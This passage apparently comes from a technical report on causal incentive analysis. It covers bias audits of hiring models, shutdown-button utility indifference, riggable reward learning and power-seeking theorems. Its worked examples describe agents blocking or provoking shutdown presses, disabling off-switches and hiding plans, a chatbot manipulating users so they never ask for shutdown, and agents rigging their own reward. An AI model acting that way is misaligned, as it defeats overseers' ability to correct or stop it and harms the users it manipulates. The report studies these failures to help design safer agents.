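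*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes an audit that measures both. The audit replaces a candidate's protected attributes, and any inputs the auditor lists as proxies for them, with the values of a privileged group. It then records how far the score moves and whether the decision changes. If the auditor of the grade predictor lists the school as a proxy, the score of a student from the other school rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The decision changes if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5.

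Barach tested the method on census data, treating a high income as equivalent to advancing in a hiring process. The size of the shift in score ranked a changed decision above an unchanged one 96 percent of the time. A cruder measure, the protected inputs' share of the total influence on the score, did so only 27 percent of the time because it ignores how close a candidate is to the threshold. The 96 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, since the same two scores determine both the shift and whether the decision changed. The audit also depends on the auditor's list. If the list contains race but not the school, the grade predictor's score doesn't move, and the audit misses the effect of race.

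Thresholds also affect what a calibrated score means. The forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 are accurate within each racial group. But once the predictor turns them into "pass" for everyone, 84 percent of the predictions for group 1 are right and only 69 percent for group 2. In general, a single threshold usually makes the same decision mean different things for different groups, even if the scores don't. Benger and Ligett (2026) address this problem in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. Their algorithm finds the best decision rule that avoids it, but it needs each person's group as an input and may have to randomise.

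Recent tests of language models as recruiters measure scores and decisions separately. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four models applicant profiles that were identical except for names suggesting different races and genders. The models returned a score from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no decision. In four combinations of model and prompt, names had a consistent but small effect on hiring scores, at most about a third of the normal variation between repeated runs. Names suggesting white men got the lowest scores in all four. The researchers designed the test partly to detect score differences hidden behind equal decisions, but report that the models didn't show this pattern as predicted. Changing a name also differs from changing a person's race in a causal model, because names signal other things, such as social class.

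In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), language models rated job candidates from 1 to 10 under eight different names each. If k of the eight versions reach the threshold, the share of pairs with different decisions is

k(8 − k) / 28.

The share of pairs of versions that receive different decisions is zero if all eight versions fall on the same side of the threshold, and it peaks at 16/28, or 57 percent, if they split evenly. In one of the study's conditions, this share rose sharply for thresholds between about 4 and 8, although the median change in score was close to zero. With the same ratings, the decision about a candidate could therefore depend on their name at one threshold but not at another.

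A decision that doesn't depend on race may also not depend on things it should. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found no overall effect of names on the scores that language models gave to CVs, though some combinations of model and job may still show one. It also found that yes-or-no decisions were often too coarse to reflect relevant changes in a candidate's qualifications, which detailed scores reflected more reliably. The first grade predictor has the same weakness, since it treats the two racial groups alike only by predicting "pass" for everyone, including the 23.5 percent of students who will fail.

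## A shutdown button and exact compensation

In the earlier cipher example, two effects of the key cancelled each other, so the agent's decision didn't depend on the key. Some researchers have proposed deliberately building in a similar cancellation so that an AI system has no reason to resist shutdown. In this method, called utility indifference, an agent that shuts down receives compensation equal to the utility it would have gained by continuing.

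In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against people. The threat isn't enough, because a capable system would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes changing the system's utility function so that an explosion counts as no worse than carrying on. The system might still turn against people, but it would probably leave the detonator alone, since a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

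### Two payments that cancel

A version with one decision and two utility nodes shows how this works. (The numbers for the button and the chatbot below are illustrative.) The agent either leaves its shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability 0.5, or blocks it so that nobody can. The task node gives a utility of 10 if the button isn't pressed and 0 if it is. The compensation node gives c after a press and 0 otherwise. The button has an arrow into each utility node, and the control rule flags the button.

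With c = 0, leaving the button alone earns 5 on average and blocking it earns 10, so the agent blocks it. If the button were in the state that leaving it alone would have produced, the agent would earn 5 instead of 10. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the button.

With c = 10, the agent receives 10 from the task if the button is not pressed and 10 in compensation if it is. Its total is 10 either way, so the incentive is absent.

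Pressing the button lowers the task payment by 10 and raises the compensation by 10, so a diagram with these two nodes needs an arrow from the button to each, even though their sum stays the same. Merging the nodes into a single total, which is always 10, removes the need for an arrow. But that requires knowing the exact payments, and it fails if they match only on average. Suppose that without a press the task pays 20 or 0 with equal probability, independently of the button. A press then always changes the total by 10, up or down, so even the merged node needs an arrow from the button. The incentive is still absent, because the average total is 10 with or without a press.

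Armstrong's formula uses averages of this kind. In every possible world where the shutdown event happens, it sets

new utility = old utility − average utility with shutdown + average utility without it.

Both averages cover the worlds that share the same history up to the event. In the example they are 0 and 10, so the formula adds 10. Because the averages depend on the history, the compensation changes with the agent's prospects. If the compensation were fixed at 10 and the agent first did some work that raised the value of continuing to 14, blocking would again be the better choice, by 14 to 12.

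### Errors in the compensation

If the compensation is slightly wrong, the incentive comes back. At c = 9, leaving the button alone earns 9.5 and blocking it earns 10, so the agent blocks it. At c = 11, leaving it alone earns 10.5, and the agent does better when someone presses the button. The table also includes a third option, in which the agent provokes a certain press, for example by misbehaving.

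| Compensation | Block the button | Leave it alone | Provoke a press | Control incentive on the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Present |
| 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | Present |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Absent |
| 11 | 10 | 10.5 | 11 | Present |

If interfering with the button takes effort, the agent's behaviour is less sensitive to the amount of compensation than the incentive is. Suppose that blocking the button and provoking a press each lower the agent's utility by 1. Leaving the button alone is then the best choice for any compensation between 8 and 12. The formal incentive exists throughout that range except at exactly 10, but the agent doesn't act on it. This fits Armstrong's argument that an indifferent system would choose the simpler plan.

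The margin doesn't grow with the task's reward, though. If the reward is 1,000 and interference still reduces it by 1, the compensation has to be between 998 and 1,002, so an error of more than 0.2 percent makes the agent interfere.

### The case for indifference

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) claim that designers can apply the approach to a reward function too complex for them to understand, and that the indifference would persist even if the agent became much more capable than the people controlling it. The second claim holds in the button example as long as the compensation is exact, because an agent that found a cleverer way to block the button would still earn 10.

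The paper's own example is a robot at a concert. It first works at the door, where it gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later at the bar, where it serves anyone with a wristband. At the door, it loses 1 if it asks for identification and 1 if a human check, which covers 1 percent of attendees, finds a mistake. At the bar, it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Half the attendees are adults, and two thirds of people look the right age.

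A robot that maximises the sum of these rewards gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Its average reward is 0.99 per attendee, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a correction when the robot moves to the bar. The correction subtracts the reward the robot can expect there, so giving out extra wristbands no longer increases its total reward. The robot then gives them only to people who look old enough, and it still serves anyone who has one.

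They acknowledge as a weakness that an agent could delete the correction without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount, which would make the correction more stable but the compensation slightly inexact. If the later earnings are positive, the agent keeps a small share of them, so it would have a slight reason to bring about the change if it could.

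### Indifferent agents that shut down badly

An agent with no incentive to control the button may still fail to shut down when it should. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study agents that make two decisions. The first may affect whether a human requests shutdown, and the second is whether to comply. They prove that the human does no worse than a neutral outcome, on average, if three conditions hold:

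- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it, and so do any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, it would be better than letting the agent continue.
- Caution: shutting down would do no harm on average, so the agent hasn't made itself indispensable.

Utility indifference doesn't ensure vigilance. An indifferent agent makes its first decision by choosing whatever would be best for its task if no shutdown request could come. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, which also appears in Carey's thesis, a human is equally likely to want the agent shut down or running. The human requests shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation raises the agent's task reward, but it may keep the human from requesting a shutdown they want. The indifferent agent therefore manipulates the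 human and then obeys whatever request it receives, which leaves the human worse off than if the agent had simply shut down.

Suppose a chatbot earns 10 for its task if it is honest and 11 if it is manipulative, because users then talk to it for longer. The compensation rises to match, so the totals are 10 and 11 whether or not the user requests shutdown. The chatbot manipulates, and half the users who want it to shut down never ask. If a user gains 1 from a chatbot they want and loses 4 from one they don't, manipulation gives users an average of

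0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.5,

compared with 0.5 from an honest chatbot and 0 from one that always shuts down.

The chatbot has no control incentive on the request, because it would still earn 11 if users made the requests they would have made to an honest chatbot. The missing requests are a side effect, like the polarisation caused by the recommender whose clicks didn't depend on opinions.

Carey and Everitt also prove that utility indifference works under four conditions:

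1. Any first decision that is best for the task, assuming that no shutdown request comes, leaves the human vigilant.
2. After any such decision, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Under every policy, the human might request shutdown and might not.
4. Under every policy, shutting down would do no harm on average.

If the penalty for ignoring a request is large enough, the agent then obeys every request that has some chance of occurring under its policy, but there is no guarantee for other requests. The first condition, however, assumes much of what a designer would want to prove, and the chatbot violates it. An agent violates the second condition if it builds a helper nobody can switch off, and an indifferent agent has no reason not to build one. Carey and Everitt, citing a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues, add that an indifferent agent also has no reason to maintain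 equipment that matters only during shutdown.

The button example violates the third condition because blocking the button makes a press impossible. This causes no problem when c is fixed at 10, but a formula that averages over worlds with a press would have none to average. Armstrong warned of a similar division of zero by zero and recommended tying the shutdown event to something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability stays constant.

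An independent trigger of this kind would prevent another problem. In Carey and Everitt's version of the formula, the agent's expected total equals its average task reward in the cases where the button isn't pressed. Suppose the task reward is 20 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed exactly when the reward would be 0. The reward is then 20 in every case without a press, so the compensation is 20 too. The agent always gets 20, compared with an average of 10 if it leaves the button alone, so it again has an incentive to control the button, even though the compensation follows the formula exactly.

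A later proposal, causal indifference, avoids this. It scores a plan by how well it would do if a request were certain and if one were impossible, ignoring the plan's effect on the chance of a request. The agent then gains nothing by rigging the button, because with no request the task still averages 10. It also has a reason to stay able to obey, so it avoids building helpers that can't be stopped. But it still manipulates the human in Carey and Everitt's counterexample, because manipulation raises the task reward when no request comes. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm imposes obedience, vigilance and caution directly as constraints. Applying it as written requires knowing the human's utility function, and they point out that an agent that knew this function would have much less use for instructions.

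An agent may also leave its off-switch alone without compensation, because of how it learns. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues compare several learning algorithms in simulated environments where people can interrupt the agent. An agent trained with black-box optimisation, which takes every causal effect into account, tries to disable the switch and to hide what it will do. A Q-learning agent does neither, because the update rule works as if the agent will take the best next action without interruption. An agent trained with one version of SARSA, another standard method, tries to disable the switch but doesn't hide what it will do.

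### A balance in what an agent learns

Some agents learn their reward function from people while already acting on it, which gives them a chance to influence what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child's reward is 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", which is harder to do well at.

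They define two properties that a learning process can have. Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, μ a possible environment and R a reward function. The process is *uninfluenceable* if it can be written as

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Here the environment alone fixes how likely each reward function is, and the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

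Σ_h P(h | policy) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history.

If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals a fact. If each parent instead independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, asking either one gives an average reward of 5.5, and the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child determines the career by choosing whom to ask.

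The child has no control incentive on the reward function. If the child asked the mother but the reward function were set by the answer the father would have given, the average reward would still be 5.5. This swap changes the reward by 9 in half of all cases, but it raises the reward as often as it lowers it. As with the button, a small change to the setup stops these effects from cancelling out. If the mother says "banker" with probability 0.6, the average reward is 6.4 for asking her and 5.5 for asking the father. The process is then riggable, and the child has a control incentive.

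A causal diagram can show that a process is uninfluenceable, because in that case the reward function depends on the environment and no path leads to it from the agent's decision. If the decision affects what the agent learns, the diagram can't show that the process is unriggable, because unriggability depends on the probabilities.

An unriggable process doesn't always remove the incentive either. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule. It gains because the reversal changes which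 side it plays when it has each goal.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable and, as a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The counterpart may need a larger set of possible environments and different reward functions. For the child with independent parents, the counterpart gives a reward of 14.5 if both parents would say "banker", −3.5 if both would say "doctor" and 5.5 if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from one parent doesn't know what the other would say, so the expected reward is the average of 14.5 and 5.5, which is 10 as before.

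The expected rewards match, so the optimal behaviour does too. The chess agent would still reverse the rule under the process's uninfluenceable counterpart, so the theorem doesn't show that an unriggable process is safe.

They also simulated the career example on a small grid, where each step cost 0.1 and the father stood closer than the mother. With independent parents, the agent learned to ask the father, for an expected reward of 5.2 rather than 5.0. It had nothing to gain from either parent's answer, so the shorter walk determined which reward function it learned. The researchers chose to treat the mother's answer as correct, and by that standard the agent averaged only 2.45.

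Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy, in this case going straight to the mother. Asking the father can't change what she would have said, so the learning process becomes uninfluenceable. But designers then have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, yet people want a shutdown button so that they can correct a system after it has started.

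## How often flagged incentives are absent, and how easily they return

Some absent incentives return much more easily than others. The agent with the shutdown button lacks a control incentive only if its compensation is exactly right, while the grade predictor's response incentive on race stays absent across a wide range of pass rates.

Carey left open how often a flagged incentive is present, but suggested that an argument similar to Meek's might show that it almost always is. Meek had proved that variables connected in a causal diagram are almost always statistically dependent. Such an argument works for control incentives but not for response incentives.

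### Meek's result

Hammond and colleagues note in their summary of the basic theory that if two variables aren't d-separated in a diagram, they are dependent in at least one distribution that fits it. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved that if the variables have finitely many values, they are dependent in almost all such distributions.

The smallest case is a diagram A → B in which both variables are 0 or 1. Two numbers describe how B depends on A: the probability that B is 1 when A is 0, and the probability that B is 1 when A is 1. Each pair is a point in the unit square. As long as A can take both values, A and B are independent only if the two numbers are equal, which puts the point on the diagonal. The diagonal has no area, so a point chosen at random lands on it with probability zero.

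In a larger diagram, A and B are independent given C if

P(a, b, c) P(c) = P(a, c) P(b, c)

for all values of the three variables. Each of these probabilities is a sum of products of entries in the model's probability tables, so the equation is a polynomial equation in those entries. If A and B are connected given C, some choice of entries violates it. A polynomial equation that fails somewhere can hold only on a set with zero volume (a set of measure zero). A diagram allows only finitely many statements of independence, and finitely many sets of measure zero still have measure zero together. So if we draw the tables from any smooth distribution, the probability of an independence that d-separation doesn't imply is zero.

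A distribution without such extra independences is *faithful* to its diagram. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024; revised September 2026) extends the result to much wider classes of models, including many with continuous variables. It shows that a faithful model stays faithful under any small enough change, and that an arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful model faithful. One of its exceptions is a room where opening a window makes the thermostat turn up the heating, so that the temperature stays the same. Others involve variables that never vary or that exactly copy another variable.

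Meek's theorem doesn't establish how often flagged incentives are absent, because utility can depend on a variable that the agent has no use for, as in the earlier example U = S + D. The nearest published work is Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They apply Meek's method to causal influence diagrams, treating both utilities and probabilities as free parameters. They prove that for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, anyone who knew the optimal policies under a large set of changes to the environment could work out the environment's causal structure and probabilities. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of another variable and never the average utility.

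But their theorem doesn't answer Carey's question. It leaves out every problem in which the decision affects utility through the environment, and those are the problems in which the control rule flags something. It also leaves out problems in which one policy is best whatever the environment's probabilities are, and these matter for response incentives. Nobody appears to have published an answer since.

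### Control incentives are almost always present

The argument below is this report's own. It adapts Meek's proof to a diagram with one decision, finitely many values for each variable, and a control flag on X. Each variable's noise term selects one of all the possible ways the variable could respond to its parents. The free parameters are the probabilities of these responses and all the entries in the utility tables.

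1. Fix a policy that doesn't randomise, a context c and an alternative decision d. Take the difference between the two expected utilities in the definition, E[U_{X_d} | c] − E[U | c], and multiply it by P(c). The result is a polynomial in the free numbers, because it adds up utilities multiplied by the probabilities of noise settings.
2. This polynomial isn't zero everywhere. In the copying construction from the completeness proof, with the policy's decision in context c relabelled as 1 and d as 0, utility drops from 1 to 0.
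3. The difference is therefore zero only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many policies of this kind, contexts and alternatives, so the exceptions for all of them together still have measure zero.
4. Two decisions tie for best in a context only if another polynomial is zero, and the copying construction shows that this one isn't always zero either. Apart from a further set of measure zero, then, each model has exactly one optimal policy, and that policy doesn't randomise.

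In every remaining model, the only optimal policy passes the test for a control incentive in every context. So almost every model with the diagram has the flagged incentive.

In each of the earlier examples, the incentive's absence depends on two quantities being equal. The greenhouse's payoff is the same at two temperatures, calm and polarised users click apolitical posts equally often, and the compensation equals the loss from shutdown.

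The argument doesn't show that the incentive is large. Carey points out that a diagram can't show an incentive's strength, and in a long chain of variables the incentive can be very weak. Suppose each variable in the chain is 0 or 1, and we draw all the probabilities and both utilities uniformly between 0 and 1. (These and the other new numbers in this section are illustrative.) Each arrow then scales the decision's effect by the difference between two random numbers, which averages one third in size. In the chain D → W → X → U, the incentive on X averages 1/27, or about 0.037, in size. In a chain with six arrows, the average is 1/729, or about 0.0014. The incentive is present with probability 1 in both chains, but in the longer one even a small loss of utility from acting on it would usually outweigh it.

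Meek has a similar reservation about his own theorem. He suggests that the interesting problems for people who learn diagrams from data involve nearly unfaithful models. One remedy for control incentives would be to require the difference in utility to exceed some margin, as Carey's impact incentive does for changes in a variable. Suppose the greenhouse program's two payments are each between 9.99 and 10.01. Under the existing definition, the controller almost certainly has an incentive to control the temperature. With a margin of 0.05, it never does, and small errors in the payments no longer affect the result.

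### Response incentives can be absent over whole regions

Suppose that one decision is strictly best in every context, and that every context has some chance of occurring. Because there are finitely many contexts, the best decision's lead over the runner-up has a smallest value, which is positive. Small enough changes to the probabilities and utilities can't eliminate this lead, so the same decision remains best in every context. The agent still ignores what it observes, so there is still no response incentive. The models without the incentive therefore fill a region with positive volume.

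In the grade predictor with two schools and equal penalties for both kinds of error, the response incentive on race is absent whenever both pass rates are on the same side of 0.5. If we draw the two rates independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the incentive is absent half the time.

That figure of one half depends on the number of schools and the range from which we draw the pass rates. With three schools the incentive is present 75 percent of the time, and with ten schools 99.8 percent, because it is absent only when all the pass rates fall on the same side of 0.5. If we draw the pass rates from between 0.6 and 1 instead, it is never present. No theorem like Meek's can give a single answer here, because the models with the incentive and the models without it both have positive volume. The same is true of material observations.

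Some absences of a response incentive are less robust. If the predictor gives forecasts and is penalized by squared error, the incentive on race is absent only if the schools' pass rates are exactly equal or race never affects which school a student attends. These cases again form a set of measure zero. If forecasts were rounded to the nearest whole percent, the incentive would also be absent in a narrow region around them.

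In the cipher example, the agent's decision doesn't respond to the key because two effects of the key cancel. If there is a 1 percent chance that the key isn't applied to the message, the agent's best policy is still to decipher the digit in the same way. But when the key isn't applied, changing it no longer flips the enciphered digit, so the agent's decision changes with the key and the response incentive returns.

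When a model lacks an intent, small changes to its numbers often don't introduce one. In the recommender example, making polarised users slightly keener on apolitical posts restored the control incentive on opinions but not the intent to influence them. Both tests for intent compare what two policies earn, so if intent is absent by a clear margin, a small change doesn't reverse the result.

### Reward functions are designed

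One objection to the argument about control incentives is that people don't draw reward functions at random. Programmers write rules that ignore some inputs, give no reward for failure, stop at a cap or set two rewards equal. "Give a reward of 10 at any temperature" is a simple program, yet it belongs to a set of measure zero among all possible reward tables. If such programs have a positive probability, the distribution isn't smooth and the argument doesn't apply to it. The thermostat is a similar case, since people install thermostats to cancel the effects of things like open windows.

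How easily an absent incentive returns also depends on which changes are realistic. In the version of the greenhouse where only frost matters, the program gives the same reward at 15 and 18 degrees because it only checks whether the crop has frozen. The two rewards stay equal even if the crop freezes at a slightly higher temperature than expected. The incentive would return if one reward changed without the other, but the program doesn't set a separate reward for each temperature.

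Boeken and colleagues also consider families of models that depend on a few adjustable settings. They show that if the probabilities vary analytically with the settings (roughly, following formulas without jumps or kinks) and certain other conditions hold, either no model in the family is faithful or almost all are. By the same reasoning, the difference in utility that determines a control incentive, for a given policy, context and alternative decision, is either always zero across such a family or almost never zero.

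A designer can use this to tell a dependable absence from a lucky one. In the family "pay k whatever the temperature is", the difference is zero for every k, so an error in k doesn't create the incentive. In the family of shutdown buttons with compensation c, the difference is zero at only one value of c. A cap has a kink, so the difference can be zero over a range of caps without being zero for all of them. In the rocks and diamonds example with reliable deliveries, every cap between 0 and 1 removes the control incentive on the rock setting. That range protects against errors in the cap, but not against the failed deliveries that brought the incentive back.

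The objection is therefore strongest when a short program computes the reward and the relevant equality is written into that program. It is much weaker when the equality involves something in the world, such as how often real users click, or when the reward comes from a neural network trained on human ratings. In those cases no code keeps the numbers equal, so they would be equal only by coincidence.

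### What "most reward functions" means

The best-known claims about how common an incentive is come from theorems on power-seeking. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid being shut down. The paper defines "most" by shuffling which states get which rewards. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions support the claim as contradict it.

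For example, suppose an agent has to choose where to stay permanently: switched off, in the left room or in the right room. The rewards for the three states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off is best in two of the six possible orders and one of the rooms is best in the other four, so two thirds of the shuffled reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. With ten rooms, the fraction would be ten elevenths.

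The measure-zero argument covers a larger share of models than the power-seeking theorems but gives less information about each one. It shows that almost every agent whose decision can affect utility through an off-switch has some control incentive on the switch. It doesn't show whether the agent would gain by protecting the switch or by pressing it, or how large the gain would be. The power-seeking theorems do show the direction of the incentive, but the share they guarantee may be only half, and that share counts every shuffled function equally.

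Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some of these functions may be more likely in practice than others. They also accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They show that the action that gives an agent more power can be optimal less often than the alternative. In one small environment with random rewards, the action leading to more power (0.75 against 0.67 on their measure) is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

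Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that counting shuffled reward functions is weak evidence of how actual agents will behave. He imagines assigning a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shuffled functions that favour a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

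Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the options. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, his name for a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred states and there are still only two rooms, about 98 percent of the shuffled functions favour entering it. Either most agents would go there, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or they would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what they would do.

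He takes his argument to support Dmitri Gallow's conclusion that one can't show that agents will seek power in a worrying sense without substantive assumptions about what they are like and what they want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for many goals, and tries to state more precisely what is true in it. But it also limits the claim, arguing that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

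Thorstad's criticism applies equally to the figures for response incentives given above, which rose from 50 to 99.8 percent only because the number of schools increased. It has less force against the measure-zero argument, which doesn't rely on counting. That argument holds for every smooth distribution, including one that heavily favours the reward functions a careful designer would choose. Its only exceptions are exact equalities, so the main objection to it is the one about designed rewards.

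### Four causes of absence

The four main causes of absence in the earlier examples differ in how robust they are. The most robust is an arrow that a function never uses, because the absence doesn't depend on any other number in the model. Context-specific independence is nearly as robust if the agent knows the context. But if the greenhouse controller's crop sensor is wrong 1 percent of the time when it reports an empty greenhouse, the controller has a small control incentive again. It still chooses the low setting, but it would earn 0.04 more on average if the temperature were 18 degrees.

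A decision threshold can remove a response incentive in such a way that small changes to the model don't bring it back. It doesn't remove control incentives this way, because those are present whenever the variable makes any difference to expected utility. When an incentive is absent because effects cancel, even a small change can bring it back, at least under the existing definitions.

| Cause of absence | Example | Would a tighter diagram show it? | Does it survive small changes? | What must one know to establish it? |
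|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused arrow | Greenhouse program that always pays 10 | Yes, by leaving out the arrow | Yes, as long as the function still ignores the input | That the function ignores the input, but no probabilities or payments |
| Context-specific independence | Temperature when the greenhouse is empty | Only with a separate diagram for each context, or a tree | Yes, as long as the rule still ignores the input in that context and the agent knows the context | How the rule branches, and what the agent observes |
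| Decision threshold | Predicting "pass" for students from both schools | No | Yes, until a probability crosses the threshold | Roughly what the probabilities are, and the cost of each kind of error |
| Cancellation | Compensation for shutdown | Rarely, and only if merging the cancelling effects into one node makes an arrow unnecessary | No | The exact size of each effect |
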